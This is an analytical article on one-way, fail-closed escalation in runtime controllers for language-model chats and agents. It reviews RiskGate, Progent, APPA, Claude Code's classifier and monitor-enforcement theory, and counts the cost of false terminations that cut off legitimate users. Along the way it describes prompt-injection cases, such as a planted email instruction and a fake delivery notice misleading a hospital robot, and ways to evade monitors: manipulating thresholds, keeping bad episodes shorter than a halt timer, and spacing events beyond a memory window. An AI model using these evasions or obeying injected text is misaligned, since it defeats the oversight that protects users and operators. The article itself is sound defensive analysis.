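# Fail-closed, one-way escalation in runtime controllers for language models

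## What the rule says and the terms it uses

Companies that deploy large language models usually run other software around them. A runtime controller is the part of that software that watches a conversation, or the run of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser), and can change, restrict or stop what happens next. It acts while the model is in use, whereas training shapes the model's tendencies beforehand. Some controllers follow a rule that in uncertain cases they may steady the interaction or end it, and may never lift a restriction they have already imposed.

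An invented conversation illustrates the rule. A woman looking after her elderly father is using a chat assistant, which runs under a controller with four states. These states, called rungs, form an escalation ladder in the order given here. At *normal* the model answers freely. At *caution* it still answers, but under stricter instructions. At *stabilise* the interaction continues in a more limited form, such as fixed safe replies, fewer tools, a more cautious model or a human in the model's place. At *terminate* the session ends. After each message a detector returns a risk score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 calls for caution, 0.6 for stabilise and 0.9 for terminate. If no score arrives, the controller moves up one rung.

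| Turn | What she writes | Score | One-way controller | Controller that can step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I sort his pills into a weekly box? | 0.05 | normal | normal |
| 2 | What would a double dose of his sleeping tablets do? | 0.45 | caution | caution |
| 3 | I think he just took tonight's tablets twice. | 0.65 | stabilise | stabilise |
| 4 | The pharmacist says he's fine. Can you make me a medication chart? | 0.08 | stabilise | normal |
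| 5 | Add a tick-box for each dose. | none (timeout) | terminate | caution |
| 6 | Make the print larger. | 0.04 | session over | normal |

Up to turn 3 the two controllers do the same thing, and both send her a fixed reply with an emergency number. At turn 4 the score drops, and only one controller lowers its level in response. When the detector times out at turn 5, that controller becomes a little more cautious, while the other, still at stabilise, ends the conversation. Ending a session that would have stayed safe is called a false termination.

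A different user who wanted to harm the father could make up the pharmacist and ask about doses again in turn 6. The controller that can step down would be at caution by then, so the model would still answer, but the one-way controller would already have closed the session.

### The loop and the formula

Controllers of both sorts run the same loop. Signals come in from the conversation, the controller turns them into a score, the score leads to a decision, the decision to an intervention, and the next turn supplies fresh signals. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, a single-author preprint, describes a loop whose parts are easy to see. A small model reads each user message and gives it an intensity $I$ between 0 and 1 and a valence $v$ between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The controller computes a provocation $P = I \cdot \max(0, -v)$, so an angry message counts and an excited, friendly one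 adds nothing. It then updates a running total:

$$\text{arousal} \leftarrow \text{clip}(\text{arousal} + gP - d)$$

where $g$ and $d$ are constants and "clip" keeps the total within bounds. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the main model to answer the evidence and not mirror the hostility, and it lowers the randomness of the model's word choice. When the hostility stops, the constant $d$ wears the total back down, and for a few turns the controller adds an instruction that the earlier tension is over. That automatic recovery is exactly what the one-way rule forbids.

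For agents, the loop is built around actions more than messages. *FIRE* (2026) runs checks when a prompt arrives, just before each tool call, and when the agent tries to stop working. It intervenes by either adding guidance in plain language or denying the tool call. Timing matters more here than in a chat, because a check that runs after an irreversible action can't prevent it.

The one-way rule itself fits on a line. Number the rungs from 0 (normal) to 3 (terminate), write $r_t$ for the rung after turn $t$, and write $e_t$ for the rung that the new evidence calls for:

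$$r_t = \max(r_{t-1},\, e_t)$$

The controller treats a missing or failed signal as a call for a higher rung, which in the conversation above meant $e_t = \min(r_{t-1} + 1,\, 3)$. A controller that can step down freely would set $r_t = e_t$.

If every reading arrives and the session starts at normal, then $r_t$ is the largest of $e_1, \dots, e_t$, so later calm readings never lower it. Failures accumulate. Under the version used above, three timeouts end a session in which every score was 0.05, even if they come an hour apart. A designer could soften this by letting a failure raise the level to stabilise but no further, and the controller would still be one-way. However, a session already at stabilise would then continue even if the detector had stopped working.

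### Fail-closed and one-way are separate properties

A controller is fail-closed if it restricts or stops the interaction when a check fails, is missing or cannot decide. It is fail-open if it lets the interaction continue in those cases as though the check had passed. Under monotonic, or one-way, escalation, the controller may stay on its rung of the ladder or go up, but it never comes down by itself. A controller can be fail-closed without one-way escalation, and it can have one-way escalation without being fail-closed.

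Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is fail-closed and reversible for individual actions. In its "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code denies an action when the server's review returns no verdict on it, for instance because a response broke off early. The denial applies only to that action. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a blocked agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path, and its next command may well be allowed.

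The opposite combination is easy to build by accident. If the controller in the ladder above ignores any turn on which the detector times out, it still never steps down, but the conversation goes unmonitored during an outage. One component of RiskGate, a design in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), has a similar problem. RiskGate may only tighten its limits or stop the agent, but if the calculation behind its forecast of coming trouble fails, it decides without the forecast.

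### Two kinds of uncertainty

"When unsure" covers two different situations. In the first, the signal is broken or absent because the detector has crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable. "Fail-closed" originally referred to this situation. finisky's blog post *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* describes a classifier whose result can be allow, block or unparseable, and an unparseable result always leads to a block. The post also notes a drawback, which is that users repeatedly have to approve actions by hand if the classifier service is unstable.

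In the other situation, the detector works but its answer is ambiguous. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controller that adds the model's lack of confidence to three other weighted terms to get a risk score $R$. The controller escalates the case if $R$ is above a high threshold, replaces an answer with a request for clarification if $R$ is between a low threshold and the high one, and otherwise leaves the model's choice alone. Scores between the thresholds are ambiguous because they are high enough to call for caution but too low for escalation.

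Some writers now also use "fail-closed" for this second situation. *Why Every AI Runtime Needs a Kill Switch*, from phionyxresearch, a newsletter that a project publishes about its own software, says a system should treat "I don't know if I'm safe" as equivalent to "I'm not safe". This broader use changes how much the rule disrupts users. Failing closed on broken signals disrupts them in proportion to outages, which engineers can count and reduce. With ambiguous scores, the disruption depends on how many ordinary conversations resemble dangerous ones, and therefore on where somebody set the threshold.

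In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "uncertainty signal" for any recorded quantity that a later component treats as evidence of uncertainty. They point out that a signal can be good enough for one use and not for another. Ranking cases for human review requires only a useful order, while runtime control, where the signal directly determines what happens next, requires thresholds that stay stable. A single number can also hide how much evidence there is. A score of 0.5 might mean strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all, and only a richer signal, such as an interval, would distinguish the two.

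Neither version of the rule helps when a detector is confident and wrong, because no signal is missing and a fail-closed rule has nothing to act on. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous operation but wrongly treated it as one the user had consented to.

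### How long "one-way" lasts, and who may reset it

A claim that a controller is one-way means little until someone says over what stretch.

The narrowest scope is a single check. A check may have several stages, and it is one-way if no later stage can lift a restriction that an earlier one imposed. Marín and Chaudhary's formal argument is about this scope. The healthcare controller is also one-way in this sense, since its overrides only move the model towards more caution. Claude Code's classifier is not one-way, because a fast first stage errs towards blocking and a slower second stage reviews whatever the first has flagged and may clear it.

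The next scope is a session. *LEASH* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer through its screen. A weaker agent starts the task, and after the first action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a stronger agent takes over until the task ends. This resembles the ladder only in being one-way, because the stronger agent is more capable, not more restricted. *Know When to Escalate* (2026) describes reversible escalation for robots that split their work between a local model and one in the cloud. A critic decides which model has control, and control may later return to the local one.

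The widest scope covers multiple sessions, as an account ban does. If restrictions don't carry over between sessions, a one-way rule binds a chat user only until she starts a new chat.

In engineering, a latch is a state that persists after its cause has gone, and releasing it is called a reset. A nuclear reactor trip, for example, stays in effect until operators reset it. Under the one-way rule, neither the controller nor the model it supervises may perform the reset. A timer that moved the session back down after ten minutes would break the rule, and so would a low score that had the same effect. The reset must come from an operator, another person with authority, or the start of a new session.

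Claude Code has several such arrangements. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and escalates to the human, or ends the process if it is running with no human to ask. Arantic's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials but not the session total, and that auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Claude Code also has a latch that keeps auto mode off for the rest of a session if Anthropic's server reports that the mode is unavailable.

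Giving the user control of the reset makes sense in this product because the controller protects the user. It makes less sense in a chat where the user may be the source of the danger. When Claude ends a chat, for example, the user can start another, so the latch holds only for that one conversation.

### What the rule trades away

The rule reduces unsafe continuations but also cuts off some useful conversations. Claude Code's two-stage check involves a version of this trade-off. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions (the false alarm rate) and missed 6.6% of the 52 overstepping ones. Adding the second stage, which can only clear what the first has flagged, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. The set of 52 is small and the company was testing its own product, but one would expect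 a controller that can step back down to block fewer harmless actions and let through more harmful ones.

A false alarm rate must be stated with its unit, which may be a turn, a step or a session. Anthropic's 0.4% is per action. Anthropic says this rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes one retry.

Given the same detector and thresholds, a one-way controller and a reversible one behave differently only after a high reading is followed by a lower one. The one-way rule helps if the danger was real and the later calm is a pretence or a lull, but it prolongs the error if the high reading was a mistake. The case for the rule therefore depends on how often a drop in the score is misleading and how bad each kind of error would be. Ending a session can also do harm. Had the controller terminated at turn 3, it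 would have cut off a woman whose father might have taken an overdose.

The rule has no standard name. It combines ideas from several lines of work, and no founding paper states it in full. "Fail-closed" comes from security and safety engineering. Marín and Chaudhary formally state the one-way part, which they call "monotonic restriction". In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose that a fallback should restrict an agent's plan or hand over to a human when the agent's surroundings no longer match the conditions for which engineers certified it. They borrow the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the agent may have to retreat to. The names of the escalation levels also vary. docs.rs' *llmosafe 0.7.5*, the documentation of a small open-source library, lists Proceed, Warn, Escalate,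 Halt and Exit. Much of the 2026 writing consists of preprints with small tests or none. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false alarm rates.

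## What can be proved about a controller that only restricts or stops

Computer security had a theory of runtime controllers long before they were used with language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and operating system file permissions work this way. The monitor has information only about what the program has done and is about to do, not about what it would do later or might have done in a different run.

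That limits which policies it can enforce. Suppose a run violates the policy at the moment but would comply again after a few more steps. The monitor can't let it continue in the hope that it will, because the program might stop right there. So in an enforceable policy every violation is final, and nothing the program does afterwards repairs it. A violation must also show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would wait forever to act. If $\hat P(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ obeys the policy, then for every run $\sigma$

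$$\neg\hat P(\sigma)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma\ \ \forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\ \neg\hat P(\tau)$$

where $\sigma'$ is a finite beginning of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any run that starts with $\sigma'$. Computer scientists call a policy of this form a safety property, whether or not anyone is in danger. It amounts to a rule that some particular thing never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt its target enforces safety properties and nothing else.

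One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows any message and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. In the second state, the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send a message. No transition leads back to the first state.

Rules that something good must eventually happen are outside the class. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, and a seller who stops has broken no rule that the monitor could enforce. The same is true of a rule that a chat user who reports an overdose must eventually get help. Help could always still come, so no finite stretch of conversation violates the rule, and ending the conversation doesn't produce the help.

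A halting monitor can't enforce a deadline such as "She gets an emergency number within 60 seconds" either. This rule is a safety property, because once 60 seconds pass without the number, the violation is clear and final. But as Schneider showed with a similar rule about waiting times, time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. A limit in program steps would be enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps, but a system that went silent would satisfy it without ever giving the woman with the overdose the number.

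### What a monitor gains from inserting and withholding actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares halting monitors with a stronger kind called edit automata, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf.

A monitor that can hold back actions and release them later can enforce some policies that a halting monitor cannot. For example, a rule might say that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit. Once the program acts, it breaks this rule until the audit happens, so a halting monitor would have to stop it at its first step. An edit automaton can hold back each action while the program continues as if the action had gone through, then release them all when the audit arrives. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this works for any policy under which an endless run is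 valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid, provided that the monitor can compute whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing counts as compliance. Such policies include the safety properties that a halting monitor can enforce and some policies that require something good to happen eventually.

Much of the apparent gain disappears because doing nothing counts as compliance. The edit automaton holds back everything else until the audit happens, but it does not make the audit happen. If the audit never comes, the automaton releases nothing, and the empty record complies.

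Insertion is the more useful power in a chat. The fixed reply at the stabilise rung is an insertion, because the controller sends the emergency number itself, whatever the model would have written. A controller that can only terminate can't do this. But even a controller that can insert can't ensure that the user reads the message or that an ambulance comes. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to insert some actions, for example because it lacks a secret key, and a chat controller can't take most of the steps that would rescue someone.

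A monitor also can't hold back every action. Their example is an email to which the program needs a reply. The monitor can't pretend to have sent the email and wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Agents that deal with the outside world constantly face this problem.

Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if its output always obeys the policy, and *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy. A controller that ended every session at the first message would be sound. Schneider had similarly observed that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, even if the stricter policy permits no runs at all. A false termination is a failure of transparency, so proofs of soundness can't rule it out, and most of the proofs that people have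 since offered for AI controllers are proofs of soundness.

### RiskGate's chain of vetoes

RiskGate, the design in which Marín and Chaudhary set out "monotonic restriction", passes each action that an agent proposes through several stages. One blocks all but safe tools when a kill switch is active. Another applies rules for the particular business, and another blocks the action if the agent's behaviour has drifted too far from its usual pattern. If $D_i$ is the verdict of stage $i$, their Proposition 6.1 gives the final decision as

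$$D_{\text{final}} = D_{S1} \wedge D_{S2} \wedge D_{S3} \wedge D_{S8} \wedge D_{S9}$$

By construction, the action goes ahead only if every stage allows it, so a stage can turn "allow" into "block" but never the reverse. This is an old result, since Schneider had already noted that halting monitors run in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies.

Proposition 6.1 assumes that the stages run one after another, and Marín and Chaudhary leave open what happens when a stage raises an exception. This is a large gap because the proposition doesn't settle whether RiskGate is fail-closed. Software that skipped a crashed stage and combined the remaining verdicts would still never turn a block into an allow.

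They do give an informal argument that the property holds when many checks run at once while a separate component, the Autopilot, tightens the limits in the background. Part of this argument seems wrong. They write that a check which has read the old threshold finishes under the "stricter prior regime", but the Autopilot only tightens limits, so the old threshold is the looser one. An action can therefore pass under a limit that the Autopilot has already replaced. The proposition still holds because no block has become an allow, but it gives slightly less protection than a reader might expect.

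The protection a conjunction gives depends on what its stages can detect. In a worked example, an attacker attempts five transfers of \$4,800 to the same destination within half an hour, each just under the \$5,000 limit above which a second person must approve. Every stage described above allows all five. A separate gate that looks at the whole sequence blocks the fifth, after \$19,200 has gone. The gate's rule applies to three or more transfers to one destination that are each under the limit but together reach it. The third transfer already meets this condition, and Marín and Chaudhary don't explain why the block comes two transfers later.

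### A theorem that always has a way out

The Autopilot controls four thresholds, and a lower threshold is stricter. If $u$ lists their current values and $\theta$ is the state of the system, the moves open to the Autopilot are

$$R_A(\theta) = \{\,u' : u' \le u_{\text{current}}\,\} \cup \{\text{STOP}\}$$

with the inequality holding for each threshold separately. The Autopilot may leave the settings alone, tighten any of them, or stop the agent.

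Forbidding the controller to loosen its limits is meant to prevent tampering. RiskGate measures how close an agent is to its drift limit as $(\tau - KL)/\tau$, where $KL$ is the measured drift and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the drift is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.085, the margin is about 6%. An attacker who gets the threshold raised to 0.16 increases the margin to 50% without any change in the agent's behavior. This attack fails if no automatic intervention can raise the threshold.

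Theorem 3.1 uses viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within given limits. Let $V$ be the set of states in which drift, bias and instability are all within their limits, and let $V^\dagger$ be $V$ plus every state in which the Autopilot has used STOP. According to the theorem, from any state in $V^\dagger$, some sequence of permitted moves keeps the system in $V^\dagger$ forever.

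The proof uses a controller that leaves the settings unchanged until the system reaches the edge of $V$, then chooses STOP, which is always available. The stopped system is in $V^\dagger$ by definition, and it stays there because nothing further happens.

The theorem assumes that STOP is always allowed and that a stopped system counts as viable. These assumptions leave hardly anything to prove, because a controller that stopped every agent before its first action would also satisfy the theorem. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this and call the theorem "deliberately weak". An operator would like to know whether the system can stay inside $V$ and keep working. For that, tightening would have to reduce risk at least as fast as drift increases it. They state this as an operating hypothesis and leave the test to later work.

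Staying inside $V$ is also a condition on statistics, which can look healthy while an agent does harm. In the five-transfer example, RiskGate's overall health score, which runs from −1 to +1, stayed at about 0.91 throughout.

### A forecast that comes late

RiskGate also tries to predict trouble. Its health score is a weighted average of three margins,

$$VI = 0.5\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.2\,d_3$$

for drift, fairness and stability, each cut off at −1 and +1. RiskGate fits a straight line through the last 50 scores. If the slope $b$ is negative, it estimates the remaining time as $t^* = -VI/b$, the time at which the line reaches zero.

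Marín and Chaudhary call this estimate conservative because the average reaches zero no earlier than the first individual limit breaks. But that makes it an upper bound on the time left, so it can overestimate that time, which is the wrong direction of error for an alarm.

The forecast can be far off, as the paper's own example shows. An agent processes 500 loan applications, and a fault in its learning gradually raises the block rate for a minority group from 12% to 38%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. At application 300, the score is 0.760 and the controller forecasts that the fairness limit will hold for another 1,219 applications. If nobody intervenes, the limit breaks after another 181.

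The score could never reach zero in this scenario. Drift and stability together contribute about 0.65, and the fairness margin can subtract at most 0.3, so the score cannot fall below about 0.35 however badly the minority group fares. It therefore also stays above 0.3, the level at which it would make the Autopilot tighten. Marín and Chaudhary concede that the forecast is distant when only one limit is failing, and point out that RiskGate tracks each limit separately. But the Autopilot's standard trigger for an individual limit fires only once that limit has been crossed. In the example, the Autopilot steps in at application 300 because the operator has set an additional target for disparity between groups.

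### Tightening that feeds itself

Marín and Chaudhary list a loop they call bias accumulation among the ways an agent system can degrade. Sparse early data leads to strict thresholds, which produce more blocks. The blocks register as anomalies, and the anomalies justify keeping the thresholds strict. A controller that may only tighten seems likely to drive this loop and to have trouble getting out of it.

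Part of the mechanism is arithmetic. If drift stays at 0.04, tightening the threshold from 0.085 to 0.05 cuts the margin from 53% to 20%, though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The smaller margin lowers the health score and tilts its trend downwards, both of which give the Autopilot reason to tighten again. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the forecast can't distinguish real drift from the effect of the Autopilot's own interventions, and they regard the resulting pessimism as consistent with fail-safe design. That would be true if someone could count on the tightening to stop, but the Autopilot's rules allow it to continue to the tightest permitted setting and then to STOP.

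They expect tightening to work the other way, with more blocks pushing the agent back towards its usual behaviour. Either effect could be stronger, and they report no measurements that show which one is. As evidence, they map RiskGate's components onto eleven failures that another team had documented in live agents. They rate their own coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

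In the loan example, one group gets too many blocks. The tighten-only rule excludes the obvious remedy, which is to loosen something for that group. The Autopilot raises the penalty for a false block, relative to that for a missed anomaly, in the component that learns the thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary describe this as a restriction, but one would expect it to make the learner block less.

That learner can choose looser thresholds from one check to the next. The paper presents this, alongside human intervention, as a slow way out of excessive restriction. RiskGate is therefore one-way within a single check and in what the Autopilot may do, but not as a whole. A patient attacker who shaped the learner's feedback could reach the looser thresholds that the rule was meant to deny them. A kill switch returns the learner to fixed conservative settings if it becomes erratic, but gradual manipulation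 may not look erratic.

### Permissions that shrink, and ways to get them back

An agent usually discovers what it needs to do as it goes along, so a rule that its permissions may only shrink would stop a lot of ordinary work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets permissions grow, but only with approval. The system keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make and blocks all others. A language model proposes changes to the list as the task unfolds. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new list permits anything the old one didn't. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once.

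In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack, and Progent sends this expansion of permissions for approval. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, that change would be an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

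Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted actions can't grow without approval. How much protection this gives depends on how approval is decided. Progent can be set to refuse all expansions, to ask a human, or to approve everything, and under the last setting the guarantee formally holds but protects nobody. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, which suggests that asking a human could be manageable. Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%.

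Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, start from a stricter one-way rule and build exits from it. In APPA, each piece of data an agent reads has a label $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of people who may see it and $t$ is how far to trust it. After the agent has read items with labels $a_1, \dots, a_n$, its own label is

$$L = L_0 \wedge a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge a_n$$

where $L_0$ is the starting label and $\wedge$ keeps only the people common to both labels and the lower of the two trust levels. This has the same shape as the escalation ladder, where the rung was the highest that any turn had called for. The label can only go down.

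The drawback is that an agent that reads one suspicious web page is itself labelled suspicious and can no longer take any action that requires a trusted label. Kravchenko and colleagues call such an agent stranded, and prove that no further reading clears the block, however trustworthy the new material is. A conversation stuck at stabilise after a single false alarm is in much the same position.

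Every exit in APPA goes through parties or software that the operator has registered as trusted in advance. An authority, which might be a human, a fixed rule or another model, can approve one exact tool call. Registered software can produce a clean version of the data, for instance with personal details removed. The agent can also open a side branch where a disposable copy reads the suspicious page. Only the copy's label drops, and the copy reports back through a narrow channel, such as a choice from a fixed list of answers. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked copy could still pick a false answer from the list.

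Unlike a reset, approving a single call leaves the label unchanged, so the next call of the same kind needs fresh approval. An attacker who tricks an authority once therefore gets only one action. A chat controller could similarly let a human approve one reply while the session stays at stabilise.

Across 6,600 benchmark episodes, APPA let agents keep 64.2% to 91% of their usefulness by the benchmarks' measures, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 guarded episodes. If those episodes were independent, the true attack success rate could still be up to about 0.2%. This estimate applies only to attacks like those tested.

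### Harm spread over several runs

Many controllers start afresh with each session, so they can miss harm caused by a combination of sessions. Suppose runs A and B are each acceptable alone, but A followed by B does harm. A transparent monitor with no memory of earlier runs must allow each of them, so it also allows the harmful sequence. To prevent the harm, it would have to block A or B for everyone, including people who wanted only one of them.

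Ligatti and colleagues write that a monitor observes only individual executions, but the theory doesn't require an execution to end when a session does. If the controller keeps its state from one session to the next, the two sessions form one longer execution, and "never A and then B" becomes an ordinary safety property that halting can enforce. Marín and Chaudhary make continuous monitoring with memory across requests one of the basic requirements of their framework for the same reason, since neither drift nor a suspicious sequence is visible in a single request.

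The controller must also keep its record of past events, or an agent can evade it by waiting. RiskGate computes drift from the latest 300 transaction outcomes and the latest 200 tool calls, so events spaced more widely than that are not counted together. In APPA, the log of completed actions only grows, and side branches share it with the original agent. An agent can therefore use a branch to keep a suspicious page out of its context, but not to hide what it has done.

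Permanent memory requires the controller to know that two sessions belong to the same person, which a user can prevent by opening a second account. It also means that a single false alarm could affect an innocent user indefinitely. Some policies can't be enforced however much the controller remembers. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different had the secret been different, and as Schneider explains, answering that requires knowing about runs that never took place.

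### Who may lift a halt

A controller that can't release its own latch needs somebody else to release it. In the single-author preprint *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) divides halts into two kinds by how long the problem lasts. If the measure of drift exceeds its threshold but falls back below it within a set time, the halt is transient, and an automatic recovery loop may resume the run. If the measure stays above the threshold for the whole period, or the recovery loop fails, the halt is persistent and only a human can resolve it.

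The human's decision is a signed record. The system assembles the evidence, which includes the drift reading, the time, the cause of the halt and a fingerprint of the agent's history. A registered person adds a decision and a reason, then signs the whole record with a private key that the system doesn't have. They can resume the run once within a stated scope, permanently refuse the action, or recalibrate the baseline the system measures drift against. An operator can also require signatures from several people, so that one stolen key isn't enough to authorize a decision.

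Persistent halts in this scheme follow the one-way rule exactly, but transient halts don't, because the system clears them itself when the readings improve. Someone could therefore prevent any single halt from reaching a human by keeping each episode of bad behaviour shorter than the time limit. The right limit is also hard to choose in advance. Fernandez tested six open models and found that the time they took to drift differed by a factor of 1.7, with one model not drifting at all during the test.

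Fernandez proves that every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed human decision. The proof assumes that somebody signs. It doesn't cover a signing device that nobody can reach, and if the person responsible is asleep, the agent stays halted. Fernandez describes the record as a way to establish who was accountable. A signature doesn't ensure that the decision is good, because a person with a valid key can approve something terrible.

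Even refusing a robot's action can leave something unresolved. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), two independent gates check each action that a language model plans for a robot. One tests whether the action is physically safe, the other whether it belongs to the mission that an operator has signed, and the robot acts only if both accept. In their example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice that the station has closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The route to 103 is safe, so a safety check alone would allow it, but the mission gate rejects it. In 240 trials, the models followed such instructions 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

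But if the notice is genuine, the refusal leaves the medicine undelivered until an operator signs a new mission. Chepuri and Srivastava also mention that an attacker could keep a robot stopped by feeding it false warnings. This is easier when the controller stops more readily.

### When the guarantee holds

These results are of little use if actions can bypass the controller. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that a monitor enforcing the rule against sending messages after reading a file must cover all of them. An agent with a command line has a great many. The monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor's state. Even a monitor that covers every action can miss a leak if it checks only the agent's label before a call. One tool in APPA's tests reads a confidential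 ledger and emails it out in the same call. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so such a monitor would let the email go. APPA works out what the label would be after the call and checks that before allowing the call.

The controller also has to detect the danger. Schneider's monitor works on events like "read" and "send", which a computer can identify exactly. No such event in a conversation marks "this person intends harm", so the controller has to rely on a detector's guess. The theorem about the rule therefore applies to the detector's output, not to the person's actual intent. It can establish that no session continues normally after a score above 0.9, which is much weaker than establishing that no dangerous session continues.

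Marín and Chaudhary defend the one-way rule by arguing that too much restriction has drawbacks but is reversible, because a human can review a blocked action and allow it later, whereas harm from too little restriction is permanent. This is mostly right for stopping a bank transfer, but for stopping the medicine on its way to Station 101 it depends on the patient. We would need evidence rather than a proof to tell whether it is right for a person in distress whose chat has just ended. The theorem about the Autopilot can't help decide because it counts every stopped state as viable by definition.

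Where stopping completely would be dangerous, a designer can keep a few actions available even when the gate is closed. A robot might still brake, put down its load or call an operator, and a chat might still show an emergency number. Each of these actions is an exception to the rule that everything must pass the gate, and an attacker who forces the gate shut knows exactly which actions are left. The actions have to be harmless in any state the system could be in when it stops. Even braking can fail this requirement, for example if the robot is in the path of an ambulance.

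## How false alarms add up when the controller cannot go back

A detector that checks every turn can be wrong on every turn, and under the one-way rule a single mistake lasts for the rest of the session. Suppose the detector flags a safe turn with probability $a$, and its mistakes are independent of one another. It gets through one safe turn without an alarm with probability $1-a$, and through $n$ of them with probability $(1-a)^n$, so

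$$P(\text{at least one false alarm in } n \text{ safe turns}) = 1-(1-a)^n$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% per turn produces at least one false alarm in 9.6% of safe sessions that last 10 turns, 33% of those that last 40 and 63% of those that last 100. If one alarm ends the session, a third of safe 40-turn sessions end early. Reducing that share to 1% would require a rate of about one false alarm in 4,000 safe turns.

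A reversible controller with the same detector gets the same false alarms but recovers from them. Suppose an alarm moves the session to the "stabilise" state. A controller that steps down at the next turn without an alarm restricts a safe 40-turn session for 0.4 turns on average, while a one-way controller restricts it for 7.2.

The same calculation applies to agents. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action for Claude Code's classifier. At that rate, a task of 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent.

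A ladder softens the problem if each alarm moves the session up only one rung. Termination then takes three alarms, and the chance of that is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{n}{k}a^k(1-a)^{n-k}$$

If the controller escalates on the third alarm and the detector gives a false alarm on 1% of turns, the chance of escalating by mistake is about 0.75% over 40 turns and 7.9% over 100. The alarm count never goes down, so the chance keeps growing, to 58% over 300 turns. Waiting for a third alarm also delays the response to real danger. If a dangerous user sets off the detector on 20% of turns, the first alarm comes after 5 turns on average and the third after 15.

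### Alarms that come in clusters

Real false alarms are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses for her work may set off the detector repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence. If the false-alarm rate per check is $a$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks lies between $a$ and $na$, capped at 1. For a 1% rate and 40 turns, the limits are 1% and 40%. The chance is 1% if the same few sessions have a false alarm on every turn and the rest have none, and 40% if no session has more than one. Independence gives 33%, which is close to the worst case, so clustering usually reduces the share of sessions wrongly ended by a controller that terminates on a single alarm.

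It can make a controller that waits for three alarms perform worse. Suppose 5% of safe users resemble the nurse and set off the detector on 20% of their turns, and no other safe user ever does. The average false-alarm rate is still 1% per turn.

| Safe 40-turn sessions | At least one alarm | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every user at 1% per turn | 33% | 0.75% |
| 5% of users at 20% per turn, the rest at 0 | 5% | 5% |

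Waiting for three alarms barely helps the nurse, because a session of hers that has one will almost certainly have three. With an average of 0.4 alarms per session, the three-alarm rule can stop at most 13.3% of sessions, however the alarms are distributed. Clustering also means that the same people keep losing their sessions, so if the nurse starts a new chat, she will probably lose that one too.

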